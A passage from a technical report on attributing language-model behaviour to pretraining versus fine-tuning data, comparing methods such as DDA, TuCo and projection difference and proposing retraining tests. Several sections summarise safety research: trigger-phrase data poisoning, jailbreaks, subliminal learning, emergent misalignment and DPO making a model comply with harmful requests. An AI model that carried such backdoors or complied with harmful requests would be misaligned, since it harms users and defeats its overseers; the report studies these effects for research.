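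Extending the sum back to the start of pretraining divides the credit for the whole output. Suppose a randomly initialised model with a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens gives the right token a probability of 1/60,000, the base model gives it 0.02, and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.9. Pretraining raised the log-probability by 7.1 and fine-tuning raised it by 3.8, so fine-tuning gets 35 percent of the credit. But pretraining raised the probability itself by only 0.02 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.88, which would give fine-tuning 98 percent. The division therefore depends heavily on whether we use log-probability or probability, a choice that has nothing to do with the training data.

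Measuring the output relative to the base model also hides any dependence of fine-tuning on pretraining. In the two-layer network f(x) = u(v·x), a gradient step changes v in proportion to u, and the change in v then affects the output in proportion to u again. If pretraining had left u half as large, the step would have changed v half as much and the output a quarter as much. Yet this measurement would still credit the whole change to the fine-tuning example.

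Something similar may be common in language models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. These directions formed early in pretraining, and vectors taken from base checkpoints still steered the model after all its later training. The paper concludes that post-training mostly adjusts how strongly a persona appears. If so, the fine-tuning examples should get credit for changing the persona, but the persona itself should be credited to pretraining.

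### Changes that any fine-tuning would cause

Subtracting the base model's output assumes that the output would not have changed without the fine-tuning data in question. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait, such as a preference for some animal, from training data that seem unrelated to it. In the paper's control experiments, the data carried no preference, but the probabilities of naming particular animals still changed. Some rose, others fell, and a few spiked before returning to their starting level.

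Animals that were likely at the start had probabilities that fluctuated more during the control run. The correlation between a trait's initial probability and the standard deviation of its probability was 0.83 across 40 cases when the training data were chains of reasoning, and 0.87 across 60 cases when they were number sequences. The paper recommends comparing a biased run with the matching control run.

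Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured the effect of fine-tuning without using gradients. They wrote facts about invented entities, fine-tuned the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 on one fact at a time, and recorded how the loss on each of the other facts differed from the starting model's. Some outputs became more likely whichever fact the model had trained on. An output measured relative to the base model therefore includes this general effect as well as what the particular example taught.

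One remedy is to subtract the output of a control model, fine-tuned for the same length of time on neutral data. This also changes the credit. Suppose the control run in the one-parameter example uses target 0, so the control model stays at 0. Extra weight on the document with target 0.4 raises both the fine-tuned and the control model by 0.2, so its effect on the difference is zero. The same document has a positive influence on the output, a negative influence on the change from the base model, and none on the difference from the control. If the control run and the real run share some examples, the scores of those examples also change, because they affect both models.

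### Contrastive outputs

The reference can also be another answer scored by the same model. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) introduced CEA, a method for tracing mistakes in generated text. People edit the model's erroneous output as little as possible to make it correct, and CEA looks for training examples that raise the probability of the error relative to the correction. Comparing the two adds little in binary classification, because raising the probability of one answer must lower that of the other. But a summary has many possible wordings, so an example can make both the error and the correction more likely just by teaching the model to write summaries.

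Since the two answers share most of their words, most of their gradients cancel. The contrast therefore isolates a factual error well, but it can change the division of credit drastically. In the earlier example with a prose direction and a chat direction, the query gradient was (1, 1), and the plain dot product gave fine-tuning 43 percent of the credit. If the alternative is a different answer in the same chat format, with gradient (0.2, 1), the difference is (0.8, 0). The pretraining document then scores 2.4 and the fine-tuning example scores 0.24, so fine-tuning's share falls to 9 percent. If the alternative instead has the same content in plain prose, with gradient (1, 0.1), the difference is (0, 0.9) and fine-tuning's share is 95 percent.

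Neither percentage is wrong. One answers "why this answer instead of another?" and the other "why a chat reply instead of an essay?"

### Debias and Denoise Attribution

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduce Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA) in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*. The method subtracts the base model's scores, averages over checkpoints and contrasts outputs. It aims to correct the scores of fine-tuning examples for what they call the base model's knowledge bias.

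Their derivation starts from the effect of a little extra weight on example z. They assume that the parameters move along an "effective" gradient, which is the example's gradient at the fine-tuned model minus some multiple of its gradient at the base model. They replace the multiple, a matrix that would be hard to compute, with an adjustable number β, and drop the curvature. In this report's notation, the result is

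score(z) = −∇f(θ_f)ᵀ [∇L(z, θ_f) − β ∇L(z, θ_p)]

To reduce noise from under- and overfitting, they also average the scores over the checkpoints θ_1 to θ_N saved after each epoch. The final formula is

score(z) = −(1/N) Σ_i ∇f(θ_i)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_i) + ∇f(θ_p)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_p)

This doesn't match the derivation. In the derived formula, the query gradient in the base term comes from the fine-tuned model, but in the final one it comes from the base model. The coefficient β has also disappeared, which amounts to setting it to 1. (The paper's intermediate equations contain a sign error as well, which would reverse every ranking if someone applied them literally. The final formula doesn't have it.)

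Switching the query gradient changes the score when the features change. In the two-layer example, the query's similarity to the pretraining input, computed with gradients of the output, rises from 2 at the base model to 4 at the fine-tuned model. With only the last checkpoint, the final formula scores that input 4 − 2 = 2. The derived formula with β = 1 combines the fine-tuned model's query gradient with the base model's features for the input, and gives 4 − 4 = 0.

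The assumption behind the derivation is harder to defend than the switch. When a model trains on an example repeatedly, the gradient at each step pushes the parameters, and later steps erode the earlier pushes. Nothing in that process subtracts the gradient at the starting point. In the one-parameter example, the score at any checkpoint is the distance to the target, so the debiased score for any target t is (t − 1) − t = −1, even for the fine-tuning example whose true effect is +0.69.

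A related cancellation applies to language models. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token. That vector is the same at both checkpoints. If gradient features stayed fixed, the derived formula with β = 1 would cancel it, and the score would depend on how much the model's predictions changed, regardless of which token was correct. In practice the cancellation is only partial, because the features also change and the correct token is an input when the model predicts later tokens.

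Even so, DDA did very well in the experiments. Wu and colleagues built a dataset called Hallucination-XSum from XSum, a collection of 204,054 news articles with short summaries. They paired England with China, Wales with Scotland, Australia with France, and London with Belfast. When a reference summary contained the first name in a pair, they substituted the second with probability one half. The altered examples made up about 2 percent of the data.

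They then fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter chat models on the data, collected 50 test summaries with a substitution and 50 without, and ranked the training examples. One article was about England's cricket win over Sri Lanka, but the model's summary named China. The training example that DDA ranked highest had a summary announcing the retirement of "former China captain John Terry".

The table gives the average AUC over the four pairs of names, in percent. AUC is the chance that a random altered example with the right substitution ranks above a random other example, so random ranking would give 50.

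| Method | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, with rescaled gradients | 57.4 | 58.4 | 56.6 |
| TRAK | 58.0 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| CEA | 58.9 | 62.8 | 69.3 |
| BM25 word matching | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| DDA | 91.6 | 89.9 | 87.2 |

The paper's headline average of 91.64 percent is the LLaMA2 figure. Over all three models, the average is 89.6 percent.

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing one at a time, using LLaMA2 and the England–China pair. The full method had an AUC of 93.5 percent, and 71 percent of the 500 highest-ranked examples contained the right substitution. Using one checkpoint instead of the average lowered these figures to 84.8 and 45.8 percent. Removing the subtraction lowered them to 67.9 and 15.8 percent, so the subtraction mattered more than the averaging.

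They also varied β from 0 to 1.5 at the checkpoint after one epoch. Results improved as β rose and then levelled off. If the subtraction worked by cancelling a component shared by both checkpoints, subtracting 1.5 times the base score should have hurt about as much as subtracting half of it. The base model's scores may instead be informative on their own. A pretrained model already gives a low probability to a summary about China when the article is about England, which could help identify the altered examples before any fine-tuning.

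Wu and colleagues scored no pretraining documents and did not retrain any model without the examples they found. They also started from models that were already instruction-tuned, so their "base" is not the model at the end of pretraining.

The final formula is better justified for the data the paper left out, because such a document's effect on the base-relative output is its effect on the fine-tuned model minus its effect on the base model. Using DDA this way would require taking the document's gradient at θ_p in both terms and multiplying the fine-tuned term by a retention factor. Without these corrections, the document with target 0.4 in the one-parameter example gets a score of −1, which has the right sign for its effect on the change but is five times too large.

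### Choosing queries whose answers changed

A simpler approach uses the base model only to pick the queries. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 10 epochs on LIMO, a small curated set of worked maths problems. One group of queries was the MATH500 benchmark problems that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and another was those that went from right to wrong.

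For each LIMO example, they computed EK-FAC scores at the fine-tuned model, using only the MLP layers, and averaged the scores over each group. They then removed the 10 percent of examples that contributed little to the newly correct answers and a lot to the newly incorrect ones, and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, was 81.1 percent, compared with 78.4 percent after removing examples at random, 77.2 with all the data and 59.6 with no fine-tuning.

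The gains were smaller elsewhere. On OlympiadBench, the method scored 8.8 percent and random removal scored 8.7 percent. Humane and colleagues ran each setting only once. Removing the same examples also gave inconclusive results for a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

This procedure changes which outputs are explained but not their scores, since every gradient still comes from the fine-tuned model. Picking only answers that changed would also bias a comparison with pretraining data, because it excludes everything the model could already do. And a changed answer may not reflect a large change in the model. Humane and colleagues compared single answers generated by taking the most likely token at each step, so an answer could change when two tokens were nearly tied and fine-tuning moved their probabilities by a percentage point or two.

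*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) also looks for prompts where two checkpoints respond differently, but it includes that difference in the score itself. The paper studies the open model OLMo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, which it had almost never done before.

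For each of 150 such prompts, they ran the new model's harmful answer and the old model's harmless one through the old model, and subtracted its average activations for the harmless answer from those for the harmful one. The average of these differences is a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They represented each of the 378,341 training pairs the same way, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to that direction.

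Reading the new answer in the new model instead worked less well, probably because the subtraction then also picks up general differences between the two models' activations.

Retraining supported the ranking. The model initially gave harmful responses to 7.6 percent of prompts that combined a harmful request with a harmless instruction. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating DPO lowered this rate to 2.9 percent, compared with 6.7 percent when 30,000 random pairs were removed. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs lowered it to 1.7 percent. The gradient-based method LESS did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed (3.8 percent against 5.1) but worse when 30,000 were removed (5.8 percent against 2.9).

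This is good causal evidence that comparing two checkpoints can find the data behind a change, but it covers one behaviour in one model family, and the retraining repeated only DPO. In another test, adding the behaviour direction to the old model's activations, with no further training, raised its compliance with these requests from 0 to 29 percent. So the old model could apparently already produce the behaviour, and DPO elicited it.

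### Projection difference

The comparison with the base model can also go into the score of the training example. Kowal and colleagues analyse a formula from earlier work on persona vectors, called projection difference:

score(z) = vᵀ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the direction of a trait, x and y are the example's prompt and answer, y′ is the base model's answer to the same prompt, and a is the average activation at one layer. An example scores highly if its answer shows the trait more than the base model's answer does.

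Suppose one training answer has a projection of 5 on the trait, and the base model's own answer has 4.8. A second training answer has a projection of 3, and the base model's answer has 0.5. The differences are 0.2 and 2.5. Training on the first answer should change the model little, because it already behaves that way. A simpler score, the vector filter, would still rank the first answer higher because it uses only the training answer's projection.

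Kowal and colleagues show how the formula relates to influence functions. They replace the query gradient with the gradient of the trait's activation. They then replace two matrices with the identity, the curvature and the one that describes how parameter changes from the training example carry over to the query. This leaves the trait direction times the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the activations, and they approximate that gradient by the difference between the two answers. Each simplification discards information about the parameters, so the link explains the formula's form but doesn't show that the formula is accurate.

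They tested the formula on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice, by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. Projection difference worked about as well as influence functions when the training topic was close to the test questions. When the topics were far apart, as with maths problems containing mistakes, it was less reliable and the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with projection difference, 57 with the vector filter and 1,161 with influence functions.

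On a real collection of assistant conversations, however, the vector filter gave the best results, even though it ignores the base model's answer. Training on the 5 percent of examples it rated safest matched the full dataset's score for following instructions and lowered the harmfulness score from 2.3 to 0.8.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares projections with influence scores by rewriting the selected examples' answers. Examples chosen by either method were about equally effective when the new answers opposed the target behaviour, but those chosen by projection were much less effective when the new answers supported it. The influential examples had above-average projections but not the most extreme ones, which suggests that an example that already shows the behaviour strongly can add little more.

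Projection difference needs the base model's answer to each prompt, which works for a fine-tuning set of prompts and answers. For a pretraining document, there is no earlier trained model to compare with, so the score can't measure both corpora on the same scale.

### TuCo

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response without using any training examples. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector, called the hidden state. At every layer, the method feeds the fine-tuned model's current hidden state to both the fine-tuned layer and the corresponding base model layer. The base layer's output is the pretraining component, and the fine-tuned layer's output minus the base layer's is the fine-tuning component.

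They sum each component over all the layers at the last token of the prompt. The tuning contribution, TuCo, is the size of the fine-tuning total divided by the sum of the sizes of both totals, where a vector's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. TuCo lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a model has two layers and its hidden state is a single number. Each layer of the base model adds a copy of its input, so a starting value of 1 becomes 2 and then 4. The fine-tuned model's layers add 2 and 1, so 1 becomes 3 and then also 4.

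| Layer | Input in the fine-tuned model | Pretraining component | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | | 4 | −1 |

TuCo is 1/(4 + 1) = 20 percent, although the two models end in the same state and a comparison of final hidden states would give zero. Nuti and colleagues want TuCo to capture such internal changes because they can influence later tokens. In a real model, Llama 2 7B, the difference between final states also shrank at first as the prompt listed more examples of refusals, while TuCo grew.

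The example also shows why TuCo is not a share of credit. The pretraining component at layer 2 is 3, but would be 2 in the base model. The extra 1 counts towards pretraining even though it exists only because the fine-tuned first layer raised the input.

In experiments, TuCo was higher for chat prompts than for web text, and it separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models. Scaling the fine-tuning component up or down by as much as 25 percent changed the models' behaviour, including how often they agreed with certain political and religious statements. Three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) lowered TuCo, and it was usually lower for attacks that succeeded than for those that failed.

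Computing TuCo requires little more than running both models, so it could help choose which responses to trace. Responses with high values are a reasonable place to start looking for influential fine-tuning examples, but a value of 0.2 doesn't justify assigning those examples 20 percent of the credit.

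## Testing a division of credit between the two stages

A share of credit implies a prediction about what would change if part of the training data were missing, and retraining can check that prediction. An experimenter would:

1. Pretrain a model, fine-tune it, and keep both checkpoints.
2. Score the pretraining documents and the fine-tuning examples with one estimator, first taking every gradient from θ_f and then taking every gradient from θ_p.
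3. Choose groups of examples from each corpus, some by score and some at random.
4. For each pretraining group, rerun pretraining without it and then repeat fine-tuning. For each fine-tuning group, rerun only fine-tuning, starting from the original base model.
5. Compare the actual change in the output with the change that the group's scores predict.

In the one-parameter example, suppose an experimenter removes a tenth of the pretraining documents, a group whose targets average 0.4. The remaining targets average −0.044, and fine-tuning halves the shift, so the final parameter falls by 0.022. If the experimenter instead removes a tenth of the fine-tuning examples and makes the same number of passes over the rest, fine-tuning is a tenth shorter and the final parameter falls by 0.072.

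| Group removed | Actual change | Predicted at θ_f | Predicted at θ_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the pretraining documents | −0.022 | +0.060 | −0.040 |
| A tenth of the fine-tuning examples | −0.072 | −0.100 | −0.200 |
| Fine-tuning share of positive credit | 76% | 100% | 83% |

Here the test would show a tilt towards fine-tuning data of 24 percentage points at the fine-tuned model and 7 points at the base model.

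The result depends on how the rerun handles the missing examples. If it repeated the remaining fine-tuning examples to keep the original number of steps, the final parameter would not change, because every example has the same target. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) kept the number of steps fixed when it removed groups of synthetic tasks from the pretraining data of models that make predictions from tables. It retrained each model from scratch and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random groups. It is reasonable either to fix the number of steps or to let it fall, but the scores have to assume the same choice as the rerun.

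### The linear datamodeling score

The simplest version of the test removes one example at a time and correlates the predicted changes with the actual ones. In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) benchmarked nine attribution methods this way, and on neural networks all nine did about as well as random scores. When they tested predictions for whole subsets, six of the nine beat random scores.

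To compute the linear datamodeling score as Bae and colleagues do, the experimenter draws M random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and trains R models on each, with different random seeds. For one query, the score is the rank correlation, over the M subsets, between

predicted(j) = Σ score(z), summed over the examples z in subset j

actual(j) = (1/R) Σ_r f(θ_(j,r))

where θ_(j,r) is the model that results from training on subset j with seed r. A value of 1 means that the summed scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order. The published figure is an average over many queries.

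To cover both stages, the experimenter would draw a subset of each corpus, pretrain on the first, fine-tune on the second, and add up the scores of both subsets. Adding scores across the two corpora matters because a rank correlation within one corpus can't detect whether the scores give one stage too much credit relative to the other.

Even the combined version is not very sensitive to errors in the division of credit. Suppose the two halves of the pretraining corpus contribute 10 and 6 to an output, the two halves of the fine-tuning data contribute 5 and 4, and the contributions add up. The four pairs of halves then give outputs of 15, 14, 11 and 10. A method that shrinks the pretraining scores tenfold predicts 6, 5, 5.6 and 4.6. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs is still 0.8, even though the method gives fine-tuning 85 percent of the credit instead of 36 percent.

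So the test should compare sizes as well as ranks. One way is to fit this equation across the retrained models:

actual change = a × (predicted change from pretraining data) + b × (predicted change from fine-tuning data)

If a and b are equal, the scores put both corpora on the same scale. In the example, a is 10 and b is 1, so the method undervalues pretraining tenfold relative to fine-tuning.

Computing the score takes M × R training runs, which Quirke and colleagues say means hundreds in practice. For this reason, *GRASP* (2026) tests attribution on pretraining data using models with only 50 million parameters. A two-stage test could reduce the computation by reusing base models. With 50 pretraining subsets and 10 fine-tuning subsets for each, 50 pretraining runs would produce 500 fine-tuned models, but the estimate of pretraining's effect would still depend on only 50 base models.

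### Tests that contain only fine-tuning data

No published study appears to have run the whole test on a language model, scoring both corpora and rerunning both stages. The claim that single-checkpoint scores favour fine-tuning data therefore rests on derivations, small worked examples and partial evidence. Bae and colleagues came close with two-stage image networks, but they scored only the first stage. The multi-stage score of Chen and colleagues covers only pretraining examples.

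Most other tests score only the fine-tuning data, but one of them compares two checkpoints. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computed TRAK scores for fine-tuning data at the original GPT-2 and again at the fine-tuned GPT-2. The original model gave a slightly higher linear datamodeling score, even though it had never trained on the data. Fine-tuning on subsets chosen with either set of TRAK scores also gave similar results. The choice of checkpoint therefore made little difference to the ranking, but the experiment can't show whether one checkpoint gives fine-tuning data more credit in total.

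*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* reports much worse results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B chat models with LoRA on data from several groups, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and checked whether each method's top-ranked example came from the same group as the test query. They also tested poisoned data, where a trigger phrase in the prompt causes harmful behaviour. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for Llama-2. LiSSA approximates the inverse curvature by repeated corrections, and RepSim compares the model's internal activations instead of gradients.

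| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion labels | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar exercises | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Maths problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Poisoned data, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
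| Poisoned data, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

RepSim's advantage is smaller on the full ranking. For Mistral, with 20 harmful examples among 250, only 16 percent of RepSim's top 20 were harmful, compared with about 10 percent for the other methods.

One of the paper's three explanations is that the curvature of a LoRA model has low rank, so the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature correction does almost nothing. But this approximation holds only in directions where the curvature is small compared with the damping, and training gradients tend to lie in other directions.

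Another explanation is that the gradients become unreliable as fine-tuning converges. When the researchers tracked accuracy through fine-tuning, the gradient methods were unstable while RepSim stayed accurate.

According to the paper, the most fundamental explanation is that parameter changes don't track behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data each moved the parameters a distance of 0.13, but the harmless data left the rate of harmful answers almost unchanged, while the harmful data raised it by 91 percentage points. However, an influence score multiplies the parameter change by the query gradient, so it can predict very different effects for two changes of equal length.

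The test also assumes that examples from the same group as the query are the most influential. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this. They fine-tuned a model on an equal mix of good and bad advice and compared EK-FAC with WildGuard, a safety classifier. WildGuard separated the bad advice from the good almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering the data by EK-FAC score changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. A method can therefore be worse at identifying examples from the query's group and still be as good at finding influential ones.

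In their main experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which the model gave harmful answers to about 45 percent of unrelated questions. They scored the examples with adapter gradients at the final checkpoint, filtered the data, and retrained 12 times for each filter, using four initialisations and three data orders. Removing a random 20 percent of the examples barely changed the rate of harmful answers. Removing the 20 percent with the highest scores lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the 20 percent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent. Repeating some examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

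They also sorted the examples by score into ten equal bins and trained a model on each. The harmful-answer rate rose roughly steadily from the lowest bin to the highest, from about 20 points below the rate for a random tenth of the data to about 20 points above it.

This is good evidence that single-checkpoint scores can rank fine-tuning examples by their real effect. It doesn't show how large those scores should be relative to the scores of pretraining documents, and the cosine similarities that Paulo and colleagues used have no natural scale.

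### Tests on pretraining data

*Under the Influence* tests the scores on models with no fine-tuning stage, where the checkpoint problem doesn't arise. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns and many facts, they also trained a model on the same corpus without the sentences that contained the pattern or supported the fact. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, so they had good reason to think the missing sentences caused the errors.

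They then checked whether three methods (the gradient dot product, TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC) would find those sentences. All three scaled gradients to unit length. To isolate the pattern, the researchers ranked sentences by how much more each one supported the correct test sentence than an incorrect variant.

For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten results contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 percent did, although BM25 word matching found them perfectly. For facts, the figure was at most 35 percent on a general corpus and 26 percent on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar on facts, and the dot product was consistently the weakest.

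The percentages are low partly because the definition of a right answer was narrow. Most of the grammatical results without the full pattern still had some connection to the reflexive. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn it.

The study confirms that scores usually point towards the responsible data, but it doesn't compare the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the effects. If scores for pretraining documents are this uneven even at the pretrained model, before fine-tuning, then part of any error in a two-stage comparison won't come from fine-tuning.

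### Unlearning as a substitute for retraining

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested their scores by making a model forget documents, because pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model again for every group is too expensive. They studied OLMo 3 7B, whose pretraining corpus is public. They sampled about 5.7 million documents, sorted them into 576 bins by topic and format, and averaged the TrackStar scores in each bin for four benchmarks.

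Like Ruis and colleagues, they took the document gradients and curvature from the base model and the query gradients from the instruction-tuned model, and assumed that fine-tuning preserves every small change in the base model. SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, drew on literature, social life and customer-support pages. The other three benchmarks, which cover science reasoning and academic knowledge, drew mostly on documentation.

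To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues trained adapters that made the model forget the highest-scoring documents in a topic, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from forgetting random documents in the same topic. On SocialIQA, forgetting the high-scoring documents clearly lowered accuracy more. There was weak evidence of this difference on the science and maths questions and none on the social science questions. On ARC-Challenge, a science reasoning test, forgetting the high-scoring documents usually lowered accuracy slightly less than forgetting random ones.

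Matlin and colleagues computed the scores for the instruction-tuned model's answers but applied the unlearning to the base model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a document's effect survives fine-tuning, which is what the identity assumption concerns. Unlearning also starts from a finished model, so it measures the model's sensitivity to a document, in the final-model-only paper's sense, rather than what the document contributed during pretraining. They did not score the fine-tuning data.

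Matlin and colleagues' totals would also need correcting before anyone could use them to divide credit. The developers of OLMo 3 repeated high-quality documents to give them more weight in pretraining, but Matlin's team removed the repeats. If the model trained on a document five times, the document's total credit should be about five times its score. The team also sampled 10,000 documents from nearly every bin regardless of its size, so each bin's average needs to be multiplied by the number of documents in the bin. Both choices make sense for comparing topics.

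### Settings where both stages can be rerun

The full test is practical with small models, and one existing pipeline already has most of the necessary parts. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. In one set of experiments, they pretrained a model the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on artificial sequences.

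Each sequence consists of several "steps", and each step can appear as many different strings of tokens, much as people can phrase one idea in many ways. A task tells the model which steps to repeat as its answer. Every task has two valid versions, which Askin and colleagues labelled aligned and misaligned. In one task, for example, the aligned version asks for the last step and the misaligned version asks for the first. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model to give aligned answers everywhere, and then to give misaligned answers for one task in one domain (a set of available steps and the order in which they can follow one another). They measured how far the misaligned answers spread to other domains.

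They also varied the share of misaligned examples in the pretraining data from 32.5 to 100 percent. On the easiest task, this hardly changed the rate of misaligned answers in other domains, which stayed between 15 and 18 percent. On the hardest task, that rate rose from about 7 to 15 percent. Misaligned answers also became more common in the fine-tuned domain, but this didn't explain the whole increase, since the rate in other domains rose from 20 to 37 percent of the rate in the fine-tuned domain.

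On the hard task, the same fine-tuning procedure had about twice the effect when the pretraining data contained more misaligned answers. An accurate division of credit would have to reflect this. Askin and colleagues did not compute influence scores, but someone could score both of the pipeline's corpora, remove misaligned examples from either, and rerun training from that point. The pipeline has two fine-tuning stages, so a pretraining example's effect has to persist through both.

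An experiment on the last part of pretraining shows that the choice of output matters too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on about 49 billion tokens and continued pretraining six copies for 500 million tokens each. Each copy was trained on a different kind of text: ordinary web text, more heavily filtered web text, writing about how AI systems should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. All six then went through identical instruction tuning and DPO, with three random seeds.

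After instruction tuning, the copies differed by about one point on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general capability. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32 points in the copy trained on ordinary web text, but by 24 points in the copy trained on safety text. The other four copies gained little or no protection. The same difference between the web and safety copies appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a maths task.

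Removing the safety text would seem to have almost no effect on refusals measured after instruction tuning, but it would have a large effect on refusals measured after DPO. An influence score computed at the instruction-tuned model can't predict the later effect, because it describes that model's output and not how the model will respond to more training.

The safety text also had to come at the end of pretraining to protect refusals. It did not protect them when 500 million tokens of web text followed. The influence formula has no term for the order of the training data. The effect of order may be small in full-scale models, though. When Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the same 500 million tokens made almost no difference.

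### Seeds, redundant documents and wording

Models trained on identical data with different random seeds give different outputs, and this noise can hide the effect of removing a group. Suppose an output varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and removing a group changes it by 0.5 points. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.25 points takes 128 runs with the group and 128 without it. For a 5-point effect and a standard error of 2.5 points, two of each would be enough.

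Noise probably also affects the two stages unequally. Rerunning pretraining adds randomness from both stages, whereas rerunning fine-tuning from a fixed base model adds randomness only from fine-tuning. Pretraining scores could therefore agree less well with retraining even if they were as accurate as fine-tuning scores. Studies vary a lot in how they check for noise. *Under the Influence* used a single seed, while *GRASP* measured variation with three seeds on 30 fixed subsets.

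Redundancy can also mislead an experimenter into concluding that removed sentences contributed very little. In *Under the Influence*, removing every sentence that the researchers could match to a fact lowered accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supports by only 3 points, from about 21 to 17 percent. Some supporting text probably escaped the filter, and a model can guess a fact from related ones.

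The same thing can happen across stages. Suppose a fact appears in both the pretraining and fine-tuning corpora, and the model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if at least one of them contains the fact and 0.1 if neither does. Removing the fact from one corpus doesn't change the probability, but removing it from both lowers it by 0.8. The test therefore needs a run with the fact removed from both.

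With that run, we can also calculate a Shapley value, which averages a group's contribution over every order in which the groups could be added to the training data. In this example, whichever corpus comes first contributes 0.8 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.4. Quirke and colleagues note that Shapley values would in principle solve attribution exactly. Summed influence scores leave out overlaps like this one, but *GRASP* includes interactions between training examples in its predictions and ranked subsets better than all the methods it was compared with.

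Wording can also skew influence scores. *Under the Influence* traced facts in the Wikipedia model with K-FAC and found that 66 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, while 19 percent mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

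Fine-tuning examples usually share a chat format with the query, and most pretraining documents don't. A method that responds to the format will favour fine-tuning data regardless of what the examples taught. CATT partly guards against this by using unfamiliar sentence patterns in its questions. A two-stage test could include each question in both chat format and plain text. If fine-tuning's share of the scores fell sharply for plain text but the effects of retraining stayed the same, the format would explain part of the bias toward fine-tuning data.

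Deleting examples also changes the size and mix of the dataset. An experimenter can avoid this by replacing the examples with neutral text of the same length, or by rewriting their answers, as in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. The experimenter then has to subtract the replacement's score when making the prediction, because the new text also influences the model.
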